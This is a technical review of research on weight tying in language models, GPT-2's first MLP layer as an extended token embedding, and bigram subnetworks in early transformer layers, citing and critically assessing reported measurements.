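Pythia-70M has 6 layers and d = 512, which gives a ratio of 2.7. For Pythia-2.8B, with 32 layers and d = 2,560, it is 0.10. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, counted what tying would save across the Pythia family:

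| Model | Parameters, untied | Parameters if tied | Share in the two matrices, untied | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70.4M | 44.7M | 73% | 37% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,011.8M | 908.8M | 20% | 10% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,775.2M | 2,646.4M | 9% | 5% |

A large vocabulary keeps the embedding's share of parameters high as models grow. XLM-R Base, which covers 100 languages with a vocabulary of 250,000, has 71% of its 270 million parameters in a single tied matrix. *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020) studies this setting. Its models are encoders like BERT, which learn to fill in masked words. After pretraining, users discard the output matrix and fine-tune the rest for other tasks.

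Untying the matrices did little by itself in Chung and colleagues' experiments, although later work often cites them for the claim that tying hurts transformers. The average score on a set of multilingual tasks rose from 62.3 to 62.7, and two of the tasks got slightly worse. The large gains came from giving the matrices different widths, which tying rules out. With the input vectors cut to 128 numbers, widening the output vectors from 128 to 768 and then 3,072 raised the average from 56.6 to 60.2 and 61.8. When Chung and colleagues kept the output width at 768 and used the saved input parameters for extra layers, the model averaged 66.2, with about as many parameters at fine-tuning as the tied baseline. These results suggest that output vectors need more dimensions than input vectors. It is unclear how far this applies to GPT-style models, because they keep their output matrix after training,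 and a wider one adds computation whenever they run.

Most developers now tie the embedding and unembedding matrices in small models and keep them separate in large ones. The list below draws on Lopardo and colleagues and on Shravan's *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026).

| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and above |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 (small models) | Llama 3 (larger models) |
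| Gemma 3, SmolLM2 | yes | |
| OLMo 2, Olmo 3 | | all sizes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | yes |
| Pythia (2023) | | all sizes, 70M to 12B |

The newest model family in this list is Olmo 3, from late 2025, and the list leaves out commercial models with unpublished weights. The list shows what developers prefer, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Above a few billion parameters, untying adds relatively few parameters, so developers could choose it even for a small expected benefit.

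Some recent designs make untying practical in small models by using fewer parameters for the input side. *Leviathan* (2026) replaces the input table with a compact generator and uses the saved parameters for a separate output matrix. Shravan computes each token's input vector from its bytes with a fixed encoder and one learned projection. In GPT-2-sized models with three training runs each, this lowered validation loss by 0.083 nats against a tied baseline. The new model doesn't tie its matrices, so part of the gain may come from untying alone.

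### What the shared matrix comes to resemble

Lopardo and colleagues repeated Press and Wolf's comparison on transformers with over a billion parameters. They needed pairs of models that differ in little besides tying. The first pair is two releases of OLMo-1B, an open model. The February 2024 release is tied and the July 2024 release is untied, and they were trained on different versions of the same dataset. The second pair is GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, and Pythia-2.8B, which is untied but has a similar architecture and the same training data.

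Each training run produces different directions in the residual stream, so token vectors from different runs aren't directly comparable. Lopardo and colleagues fitted either the best rotation or the best linear map from one matrix to the other, then averaged the cosine similarity between each token's mapped vector and its vector in the other matrix.

| Matrices compared | OLMo: no map | Rotation | Linear map | GPT-Neo/Pythia: no map | Rotation | Linear map |
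|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

Fitting a map produces some agreement even between random matrices. A linear map fitted between two random V-by-d matrices gives an average cosine of about √(d/V). For OLMo-1B, with 2,048 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, this is 0.20, and the best rotation gives about 0.17. The fitted values in the table are well above these baselines, and in both pairs the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix.

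Comparing a token's nearest neighbours in two matrices doesn't require fitting a map between them. In OLMo-1B, a token's ten nearest neighbours in the tied matrix overlap by 73% with those in the untied output matrix and by 50% with those in the untied input matrix. Between Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied), the overlap is 71% for the output matrix and 37% for the input matrix. Between GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied), it is only 41% for the output matrix and 37% for the input matrix, while Pythia's own two matrices overlap by 61%. Other differences between GPT-Neo and Pythia evidently matter more than tying.

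The tied matrix also resembles the untied model's output matrix in the lengths of its vectors. After 10,000 training steps, nearly all the input embeddings of the untied OLMo-1B have lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their initial lengths, regardless of token frequency. In both the untied model's output matrix and the tied matrix, length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then falls for the most common tokens. This fall is consistent with McDougall and colleagues' finding that function words have short vectors in GPT-2 Small.

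To explain the resemblance, Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients that the shared matrix received from its input and output uses. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient norm. Untied models show a similar imbalance. By step 20,000, the output vectors of the untied OLMo-1B had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors.

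They then tested the explanation by multiplying the input-side gradients by five during training. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but together they close only about an eighth of the gap between the two similarities, and each setting had only one training run. If the 30:70 split between input and output gradients had otherwise stayed the same, the multiplication would have made it 150:70, with the input side supplying two thirds of the signal. But the matrix was still much more like an output matrix, so the size of the gradients seems to explain only a small part of the bias.

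Part of the difficulty may come from using the untied input matrix for comparison. Early in training, that matrix is still close to its random starting point, and no other matrix can resemble random numbers. At step 1,000, the similarity to the untied input matrix after rotation was 0.172 without gradient scaling and 0.173 with gradients multiplied by ten, almost exactly the 0.17 expected for random matrices.

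Lopardo and colleagues also argue that the bias harms the early layers. To test this, they trained a tuned lens on each model for the same number of steps. At the input, the lens's prediction diverged from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The difference was larger between GPT-Neo (17 bits) and Pythia (7 bits), and between the two Qwen3 models (25 and 12 bits).

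The larger figures are doubtful. In the direction of the KL divergence that Belrose and colleagues use, a uniform guess over V tokens is never more than log₂ V bits from the target, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo and about 17 for Qwen3. The larger figures exceed these limits, so if Lopardo and colleagues used the same direction, those lenses did worse than guessing uniformly and had probably not finished training. Before training, the lens at the input of a tied model reads out the symmetric direct path, which favours repeating the current token, so training has to change it more than the lens of an untied model. The gap between tied and untied models may partly reflect this difference. Lopardo and colleagues also note that later layers could compensate for any early mismatch.

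Scaling the input gradients did not consistently improve results on downstream tasks, and perplexity on WikiText-2 worsened from 35.7 to 36.6. The paper also doesn't compare the losses of a tied and an untied model trained on the same data. Three model pairs and the LSTM results of 2016 provide fairly good evidence that tied matrices resemble output matrices. It is plausible that this makes large transformers worse, but it hasn't been tested directly.

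### Pseudo-inverse tying

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, propose a different link between the matrices. Instead of W_U = W_Eᵀ, they require

W_E W_U = I

where I is the d-by-d identity matrix. This is the opposite order from the direct path W_U W_E. Under the new condition, turning a residual vector into V logits with W_U and then adding up the token embeddings, each weighted by its logit, returns the original vector. W_E is then the pseudo-inverse of W_U, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix with more rows than columns can have.

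They build the condition into the parameters. Let Z be a V-by-d matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, so that ZᵀZ = I, and let T be an invertible symmetric d-by-d matrix. They set

W_U = Z T and W_E = T⁻¹ Zᵀ

so W_E W_U = T⁻¹ ZᵀZ T = I for any values of Z and T that meet these requirements. To convert an existing model, they split its embedding matrix into a factor with perpendicular unit columns and a factor that stretches and mixes dimensions, and keep the first as Z. When training from scratch, they generate Z at random. They write T as L Lᵀ, where L is triangular with positive diagonal entries, so T always stays invertible. Training then adjusts L and the transformer's layers, while Z by default stays frozen.

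The extra computation is small. T has d² entries regardless of vocabulary size, and running time stayed within about a tenth of ordinary tying. The loss of freedom is larger. With Z frozen, no token's vectors can change separately from those of other tokens. Leaving LayerNorm aside, the direct path becomes

W_U W_E = Z T T⁻¹ Zᵀ = Z Zᵀ

T cancels, so the direct path stays symmetric and training can't change it. This may explain the poor results when models are trained from scratch, where each token keeps its random vector in Z throughout training. The three models that Gu and colleagues trained this way had final training perplexities of 50.2, 56.1 and 65.0, compared with 17.7, 36.6 and 18.3 with ordinary tying.

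The method did better in continued training of existing models. Compared with ordinary tying, it lowered perplexity from 32.5 to 15.8 for Granite4-350M-Base and from 34.0 to 28.1 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Of three Cerebras-GPT models, one improved clearly, one barely changed and one got worse. All of these results were measured on the training text. After light fine-tuning on code and mathematics, the converted models mostly outperformed their tied counterparts, but by at most 1.3 percentage points.

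Gu and colleagues motivate their method with a "drift" between the input and output sides of tied models, and report non-zero distances between the two for every tied baseline. But they compute each distance between the embedding matrix and the transposed output matrix, which should be zero under exact tying because the two matrices are the same. Either the baselines were not exactly tied or the measurement included something else. They also expect their method to make the logit lens more reliable, but they don't test the lens.

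### Comparing input and output vectors

Embedding and unembedding vectors from the same model are directly comparable, whether or not the model ties them, because their dot products are the entries of the direct path's table. In OLMo-1B, which is untied, the average cosine between a token's embedding and its unembedding vector is only 0.012.

Random initialisation makes each token's embedding and unembedding nearly perpendicular, and because tokens rarely follow themselves, training puts little pressure on them to align. But the two matrices still have much in common. After a linear map, the cosine rises to 0.574, compared with 0.20 for random matrices. Tokens with similar embeddings also tend to have similar unembeddings, although the two matrices use different directions of the residual stream.

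In an untied model, an interpreter therefore has to pick the matrix that fits the question. W_E shows which tokens an early neuron responds to, and W_U shows which tokens a write to the residual stream promotes. If a late head strongly promotes "Paris", the cosine between its output and the embedding of "Paris" could still be near zero.

A tied model uses the same vector to embed a token and to compute its logit. This makes the test easier to run, since there is only one vector to check, but the result is harder to interpret. A write along the vector of "Paris" in a middle layer may raise the logit of "Paris", or it may give later layers the information that "Paris" is the current token. Ablating the later layers' access to that write can distinguish these two effects. The logit lens has the same problem in the first layers, where it tends to return the current token.

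Tied matrices are also identical only before processing. Folding and centring change W_U but not W_E, so the two matrices differ in processed GPT-2, even though the original model uses a single matrix for both.

Some properties of the embeddings don't depend on tying. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of "run" in the input matrices of six models, some tied and some untied, and found mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. Results about early layers are less certain to carry over between tied and untied models. GPT-2 is tied, so it starts from vectors shaped largely by prediction, and its first layers may do work that W_E can do in an untied model.

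## The first MLP layer of GPT-2 as an extended token embedding

GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, so each token's input vector also serves as its unembedding vector, which may make it an awkward input for later layers. Researchers who reverse-engineered GPT-2 Small came to suspect that those layers make little use of it. For example, when a head in layer 9 depends on which token is at an earlier position, it seems to get that information mainly from what MLP0 wrote there, and much less from the token's column of W_E. If so, MLP0 effectively acts as a second stage of the embedding.

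Some of the discussion was informal. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Arora asked what it meant to call MLP0 "basically part of the embed", and whether something similar held for every size of GPT. Neel Nanda writes more broadly in the TransformerLens notebook *Exploratory Analysis Demo* that language models often use many early-layer parameters to turn tokens into "a more sensible internal format". Nanda offers this as background and doesn't measure it there. The measurements come from studies of particular tasks.

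### What the circuit studies measured

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with words like "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and on average the model gives the correct name a logit 3.56 above the other's, which makes it about 35 times as likely. The circuit they describe consists of 26 attention heads. They also knocked out the MLPs one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The model still did the task well without any single one of the later MLPs, but when they knocked out MLP0, the first layer's MLP, it gave the wrong name the higher logit.

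The replacement keeps the information that a position holds a name but discards which name it is. The names' columns of W_E stayed in the residual stream, so later heads could in principle have read the names from there. The model still failed, which suggests that those heads depend on MLP0's output. But some information about the names must have reached the model's output by another route, because the model favoured the name that occurs twice. Without any such information, it would have favoured neither name on average.

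The size of the effect is also weaker evidence that MLP0 acts as an embedding than it seems. Knocking out all eleven later MLPs together brought the logit difference to −1.1, about as much damage as knocking out MLP0 alone, and nobody regards those eleven as an embedding. Wang and colleagues also left W_E in place throughout, so they didn't compare it directly with MLP0.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. GPT-2 Small gives such numbers 81.7 percentage points more probability than the rest. Heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the end of the prompt to the "32" and pass it on, and MLPs 8 to 11 then raise the logits of larger numbers. To find out where those heads get the "32", Hanna and colleagues replaced it with "01" along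 one path through the model at a time and left the other paths unchanged.

The heads' value vectors depended mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and on three heads in the first layer. MLP0 didn't depend on any first-layer head, so Hanna and colleagues conclude that it works mainly from the token embedding, as one would expect of an extended embedding. However, the heads also use MLPs 1 to 3, so the extension isn't limited to MLP0. The maps of important paths don't include the token embedding as a source, so they can't show how much the heads read from it directly.

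Hanna and colleagues also found that the embeddings of the two-digit years already lie in numerical order when projected onto two dimensions, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. MLP0 therefore doesn't have to create this order, though it may put it into a form that later heads can use. A third study of GPT-2 Small, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), looked at prompts that continue a series such as "1 2 3". It reports that MLP0 and MLP9 are highly important. It suggests that MLP0 may matter because it acts as a "further embedding", but doesn't test this explanation separately.

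McDougall and colleagues cite the indirect-object and greater-than studies for the finding that MLP0's output is often more important than the embedding layer where a circuit needs the value of an input token. Their own appendix contains something closer to a side-by-side comparison. It concerns L10H7, head 7 in layer 10, which lowers the logits of tokens it attends to. In the indirect-object task, this head attends more to the right name than to the other one. Let q be the vector from which the head computes its query, and let k_A and k_B be the residual stream vectors at the two names, all after normalisation. The difference in attention score is then, up to a constant factor,

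Δs = qᵀ W_QK (k_A − k_B)

Each k is a sum of everything written at that position, including the token embedding, so Δs splits into one term for each component. On the key side, the largest contributions come from MLP0. This is good evidence that, for one head in one task, MLP0's output distinguishes the two names more strongly than the raw embedding does.

### Building the effective embedding

MLP0 comes after the first attention layer, so in running text its output also depends on other tokens. McDougall and colleagues wanted a single vector for each token, one that they could put in the place of W_E in calculations with the weights. They therefore ablate the attention and define the effective embedding as a function of the input token alone. For a token with column e_t in W_E, the steps are to skip the first attention layer, apply the MLP's LayerNorm to e_t and run MLP0 on the result:

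m_t = W_out σ(W_in LN(e_t) + b_in) + b_out

Doing this for all 50,257 tokens gives a matrix of the same shape as W_E. McDougall and colleagues write this matrix as MLP0(W_E). MLP0 has about 4.7 million weights and W_E has 38.6 million, so MLP0 can't store a separate new vector for every token and has to compute m_t from features that many tokens share.

The formula leaves out GPT-2's position vector, which is part of MLP0's input. It also leaves out e_t, which stays in the residual stream, where m_t is added to it. One can use e_t + m_t instead, and the choice can matter. For example, if MLP0 has learned to cancel part of the embedding, m_t contains a negative copy of that part, and only the sum shows what later layers receive.

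A further option is to keep the first attention layer but let each position attend only to itself. Every attention weight is then 1, and the twelve heads together write

a_t = Σ_h W^h_OV LN(e_t)

MLP0 then takes e_t + a_t as input instead of e_t, which restores a part of the model's processing of single tokens that the basic recipe leaves out. Wang and colleagues note that one first-layer head, 0.10, attends strongly to the current token in ordinary text, so a_t may not be negligible.

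| Version | Includes e_t | Attention | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0's output alone (McDougall and colleagues) | no | none | 0 |
| MLP0's output plus the embedding | yes | none | 0 |
| Self-attention version | optional | current token only | 0 |
| Stream after layer 0 in a real sentence (Wang and colleagues) | yes | unrestricted | 0 |
| Context-free state (McDougall and colleagues) | yes | current token and start marker | 0 to 9 |

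The fourth version isn't an effective embedding in the strict sense, because first-layer heads may have mixed in information from other words in the sentence. The last version extends the idea to all layers before a given head. It allows attention to the marker at the start of the text as well as to the current token, because many GPT-2 heads attend to that marker when there is nothing else to attend to.

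### Deleting the token embedding

McDougall and colleagues chose to stop at MLP0 because subtracting e_t from the stream just after MLP0 writes to it barely changes the loss (from 3.047 to 3.044), a result they credit to Ryan Greenblatt. After the subtraction, everything from layer 1 onwards, including the unembedding, receives a stream without e_t.

The loss is averaged over the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 documents, or about three million positions, and the change in loss corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 21.05 to 20.99. McDougall and colleagues give no margin of error, so it is unclear whether the improvement is real. The argument for the effective embedding hardly depends on that. If later layers relied on the raw embedding to identify tokens, deleting it should have raised the loss considerably, much as knocking out MLP0 ruined the indirect-object task.

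The test is strong evidence that layers 1 to 11 can do without e_t, but weaker evidence that they use MLP0's output instead, because the first-layer heads have also written to the stream by then. A head that attends to its own position writes W_OV LN(e_t), a linear copy of part of the embedding, which the subtraction doesn't remove. To show that MLP0's output is sufficient, one would also have to replace it in running text with the context-free m_t and check whether the loss stays low.

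The average could also hide a real loss of information at some positions if the model predicts better elsewhere, either because the direct path no longer pushes it towards repetition or because the LayerNorm scale changes. Measuring the prediction loss separately for particular kinds of token, such as rare names, would show whether this happens.

### How well it stands in for a real key

The deletion result concerns the whole model. McDougall and colleagues also checked how well the effective embedding describes what one head reads in practice. They took the 5% of predictions on which L10H7 helped most, and picked the two tokens in each context to which it attended most, leaving out the start marker. They then replaced the head's key input k at each of these tokens by its projection onto the effective embedding:

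k′ = ((k · m_t) / (m_t · m_t)) m_t

This keeps only the part of k along m_t. If the head identified tokens by m_t alone, its attention would barely change.

The median change in attention was −0.09, and for a quarter of the tokens attention fell by 0.19 or more. Attention to these tokens had averaged only 0.21, so the loss is substantial. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the effective embedding doesn't faithfully capture the head's attention.

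When they repeated the test with the context-free state from just before layer 10, the median change shrank to −0.06. Part of what the basic recipe misses is therefore further processing of the same token in layers 1 to 9, which fits the role of MLPs 1 to 3 in the greater-than circuit. The rest probably depends on context, since the context-free state contains almost nothing about other tokens. A key in running text can carry information about a token's position or its neighbours, and the projection removes all of it.

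Neither projection was onto e_t, so this check doesn't show whether m_t is a better stand-in than the raw embedding. It also covers only one head, in cases selected because the head mattered most there. The result still matters for weight analysis, because a pattern in the effective embedding may account for only part of a head's behaviour on real text.

### Reading the weights of later heads

If a head reads MLP0's output, the usual table for what it writes, W_U W_OV W_E, is misleading. The matrix W_OV may respond to directions that MLP0 uses and W_E doesn't, so that a head which copies words perfectly well looks as if it did nothing in particular. The corrected table is

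W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

Wang and colleagues used a related calculation to check their "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They took the residual stream after layer 0 at each name, multiplied it by the head's W_OV, and applied the final LayerNorm and W_U. They then counted how often the original name had one of the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These heads are in layers 9 and 10, so the stream after layer 0 is already close enough to their usual input for this calculation to reveal the copying.

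The effective embedding can also replace W_E when calculating where a head attends. For two tokens t and u, the score m_tᵀ W_QK m_u indicates how strongly a position holding t attends to one holding u. "Duplicate token heads" attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence, so their score should be highest when t and u are the same token. McDougall and colleagues found this pattern to be much clearer with effective embeddings on the query side than with unembedding vectors. In GPT-2, those unembedding vectors are the columns of W_E, apart from folding and centring, so the result is also evidence that these heads use MLP0's output more than the token's embedding to identify the current token.

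One can chain two heads in the same way. If an earlier head attends to token t, it writes W_OV m_t, and a later head may use this as part of its query. Its score for a position holding u then contains the term

(W_OV m_t)ᵀ W_QK m_u = m_tᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK m_u

McDougall and colleagues computed this for name movers and later heads to find out whether copying a name makes the later heads attend to that name more or less.

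Splitting m_u into m̄ + δ_u, where m̄ is the average over the vocabulary, helps in such calculations. On the key side, m̄ adds the same amount to the score of every position, so the attention softmax cancels it and only δ_u affects where the head attends. On the output side, m̄ is not cancelled and acts like a fixed bias in what the head writes. A large m̄ can make all effective embeddings have high cosine similarity to each other even if later heads can easily distinguish them.

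One use of the corrected table is finding successor heads. *Successor Heads* (Gould et al., 2023) gave this name to attention heads that move a token with a natural order one step forward, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from a number to the next one. To test a head, one computes m_t for "Monday", multiplies it by the head's W_OV and then by W_U, and checks whether "Tuesday" has the highest logit among the days of the week. A copying head would give "Monday" the highest logit. Repeating this for numbers, months and other series gives the head a score without running the model on any text. The score describes what the head would write if it attended to a token with no context, but it doesn't show whether the head attends to such tokens in real text.

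The extended embedding does not apply to the attention heads of the first layer, because they run before MLP0 and can read only the token and position vectors. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) therefore starts its analysis of GPT-2's first attention layer from these vectors, not from an effective embedding.

### Whether tying is the reason

McDougall and colleagues introduce the effective embedding by noting that GPT-2 Small ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, which "may change how it learns certain tasks". A tied W_E has to work for the output as well as the input, but MLP0 can compute a second vector that suits the later layers and breaks the symmetry of the direct path. Arora reports that in GPT-2, multiplying a token's embedding by the unembedding matrix nearly always gives that same token the highest logit, so something in the model has to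 counteract the direct path's bias towards repetition.

An argument from expressive power also supports this explanation. Suppose the later layers of an untied model work best with some vector v_t for each token t. W_E is a lookup table, so training could store v_t directly in column t, and MLP0 would not need to transform single tokens. A tied model can't do this without also changing its unembedding. If tying is the main reason for MLP0's role, removing W_E's output from the residual stream after MLP0 should harm an untied model much more than it harms GPT-2.

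But an untied model might not use its lookup table that way. The first attention layer also reads W_E, and it may need different vectors from those that suit later layers. Training also changes an untied input table slowly, and it updates each column only when that column's token occurs. It updates MLP0's weights at every position, so MLP0 may learn useful processing that a rare token's column would take much longer to acquire. Nanda's remark about converting tokens to a more sensible format also applies to any model with a tokenizer, tied or untied.

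The evidence from other models is thin. McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings as keys in GPT-2 Medium and recovered two of the three heads that most strongly oppose the right answer in the indirect-object task. The method therefore works in a second size of GPT-2, but that model also ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-Neo models are tied too, but their embeddings behave differently. According to Arora, they all share a large constant offset, so multiplying any of them by the unembedding matrix ranks the token with the longest vector first. Tying alone evidently doesn't determine what the first layers have to correct.

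Pythia's embedding and unembedding matrices are untied, and its effective embedding is even easier to define. Because attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer and there are no separate position vectors, MLP0 reads only the current token's embedding. Two findings suggest that MLP0 is important for processing single tokens in Pythia too. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2 and in the untied Pythia and Llama 2 models. Chang and Bergen (2025) found that the small subnetworks that predict bigrams are concentrated in the first MLP in both Pythia and GPT-2. These findings count against tying as the only reason for MLP0's role, but they don't show that Pythia's later layers could work without W_E.

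McDougall and colleagues ran the deletion test only on GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and the result may not hold for current large models, most of which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The two releases of OLMo-1B would make a good first comparison, since only one of them ties its matrices. If the loss changed little in both, that would mean the first layer takes over from the embedding whether or not the matrices are tied.

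## How the first layer turns the current token towards the next

At the token "Barack", the residual stream starts as that token's embedding and should end up pointing towards the unembedding vector of "Obama". The deletion test in GPT-2 Small suggests that much of this change could happen early, since later layers don't need the original embedding. But the test would give the same result if the first layer only re-encoded the current token.

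Chang and Bergen looked for a small part of a trained model that can predict the next token from the current one alone. They define a bigram subnetwork as a set of weights that produces predictions close to bigram probabilities when all other weights are zero.

### Searching with a mask

A weight is either in the subnetwork or out of it, and gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly. Continuous sparsification, which Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, developed for pruning image classifiers, gets around this with a soft choice that hardens during training. It gives each weight w a second number m and replaces the weight with

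σ(β m) × w, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The factor σ(β m) is the weight's mask value, between 0 and 1. As β grows, the mask value moves towards 1 if m is positive and towards 0 if m is negative.

Savarese and colleagues trained the weights and the mask together. Chang and Bergen freeze the weights and train only the mask. They also leave the embedding, unembedding and LayerNorm parameters out of the mask, so these always keep their trained values. Every m starts at 0, which puts each weight at half strength, and β grows by 0.1% per step. After 5,000 steps β is about 150, so even m = 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.999. The training loss is

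cross-entropy between bigram and masked-model predictions + λ × (average mask value)

The second term penalizes every weight the mask keeps. With λ = 0, nothing discourages the mask from keeping irrelevant weights, and most masks keep about half of the model.

Chang and Bergen ran the search on eight models with up to a billion parameters. In each, the surprisals of the best subnetwork had a correlation of at least 0.961 with those of a bigram model, while the full models scored between 0.58 and 0.74. Some of these top scores come from masks trained without the penalty, so the sparser subnetworks are more informative. For five models, Chang and Bergen picked the sparsest one whose correlation was within 0.04 of the unpenalised one:

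| Model | Weights the mask covers | Weights kept | Share kept | Correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 84.9M | 7.24M | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 805.3M | 1.38M | 0.17% | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 Small | 84.9M | 0.90M | 1.1% | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 Small, retrained | 84.9M | 0.92M | 1.1% | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 707.8M | 0.73M | 0.10% | 0.946 |

Allowing the subnetwork more weights improves the correlation up to about 10 million weights, where it levels off regardless of model size. This makes sense if the task determines how many weights are needed, because all these models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and therefore bigram tables of about the same size. When the subnetwork of Pythia 1B generates text, it produces phrases such as "the most of the most popular in the first time", in which neighbouring words fit together but the whole phrase is meaningless.

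### Where the weights are

The first MLP holds more of the subnetwork's weights than any other MLP or attention layer. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, all the MLPs together hold 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights, the value and output matrices of attention heads hold 11.6%, and the query and key matrices hold only 6.3%. A bigram prediction doesn't depend on earlier tokens, so it has little need for the query and key weights, which determine which positions a head attends to. The value and output matrices can still help, because when a head attends to the current token's position, they transform that token much as an MLP does, but linearly.

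The subnetwork also changes during training. The full model's predictions come close to bigram statistics early on, then move away from them as it learns to use more context. The subnetwork keeps improving for more than two thousand steps after that. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of half a million weights reaches an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000, when its weights are spread over more layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training may reuse some of these weights for more refined predictions.

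### Measuring the turn

To study the full model rather than one reduced by a mask, Chang and Bergen collected residual stream vectors for 128,000 tokens in context and fitted two linear maps at each layer. One maps the vectors after that layer back to the input embeddings, and the other maps them forward to the final vectors that enter the unembedding. They fitted both with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

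Chang and Bergen then use each map's eigenvalues to measure how much it rotates vectors. A d-by-d map has d eigenvalues, some in complex pairs a ± bi. The magnitude √(a² + b²) is a stretching factor, and the angle of a + bi measures rotation. A map that turns a plane by 30 degrees has the eigenvalues cos 30° ± i sin 30°, with an angle of 30 degrees. A map that doubles every vector has only the eigenvalue 2, with an angle of 0. They take the median angle over all d eigenvalues. For comparison, a large matrix of independent random numbers has a median angle of about 90 degrees.

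| | Back to input: before first layer | Back to input: after | Forward to output: before first layer | Forward to output: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, full model | 0.0° | 56.2° | 70.5° | 46.3° |
| Pythia 160M, bigram subnetwork | 0.0° | 47.0° | 68.5° | 34.5° |

By this measure, just one of the 36 layers in GPT-2 Large covers about a third of the distance to the output. The bigram subnetworks reproduce the turn, though less strongly in Pythia 1B. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model show much less of it. The full models also show the turn, so it isn't an artefact of the mask.

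The angle is still a coarse measure, because it weights all directions equally, however much they matter for prediction. It also doesn't measure how accurately the maps recover the vectors. A turn away from the input embeddings doesn't mean that the model has lost information about the current token. Later layers could use the first layer's output as an effective embedding while it also points towards likely next tokens.

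In newer and larger models, most next-token predictions seem to form after the first layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the first layer, the lens ranks the model's final top token first at about 20% of positions, and this rises to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the layers. In the two 32B models, the plain logit lens finds almost none of these predictions until roughly the last fifth of the layers, which write the top token in a form the unembedding can decode.

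The first layer may contribute little even to the 20%, since Chang and Bergen's learned linear map already produced good bigram predictions from the embeddings alone. To attribute those predictions to the first layer, one would have to compare the lens after that layer with a lens on the embeddings.

### Removing the subnetwork

To test whether the model depends on the bigram subnetwork, Chang and Bergen set its weights to zero, left the rest unchanged and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of web text. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen weights, distributed the same way across the model. This made almost no difference, while removing the bigram subnetwork raised the loss drastically. Without the subnetwork, GPT-2 Large continued a prompt with only line breaks.

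A second comparison used masks trained to imitate the full model's predictions instead of the bigram table, which is a nearly optimal way to prune the model. Removing the bigram subnetwork did about as much damage as removing one of these pruned subnetworks, and sometimes more, although the pruned subnetworks were slightly larger. In Pythia 1B, the pruned subnetwork contains 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times as many as expected by chance. In GPT-2 Small, it contains 14%, about seven times chance. The sparsest pruned subnetworks make predictions closer to a bigram model's than to the full model's, so predicting bigrams seems to be the best use of a very small number of weights.

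The random control matches the number and location of the weights but not their size. The penalty is the same for a small weight as for a large one, so the mask probably tends to select large weights, and removing large weights generally does more harm. A control also matched for size would show how much of the damage is due to their size.

The damage is also too severe to come from losing bigram knowledge alone. A model without that knowledge could still use the rest of the text, for instance to repeat a name from an earlier sentence, but the damaged model can only repeat one token. The later layers probably rely on the output of these same weights, as the studies of MLP0 in GPT-2 Small suggest. Chang and Bergen don't claim that trained models first make a bigram prediction and then refine it.

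### The same pattern before training

Chang and Bergen also searched a randomly initialised Pythia 1B, and the first MLP again held the largest share of the subnetwork. That is awkward for this account, because an untrained model could not have stored any bigrams there.

They reply that the search itself trains the mask on next-token predictions, and that learning bigrams in the first layer may be inherent in combining a transformer with this kind of loss, perhaps because earlier layers receive larger gradients. They also point out that random models give lower correlations:

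| Model | Trained model | Random model | Random layers, trained embedding and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 |
| GPT-2 Small, retrained | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 |

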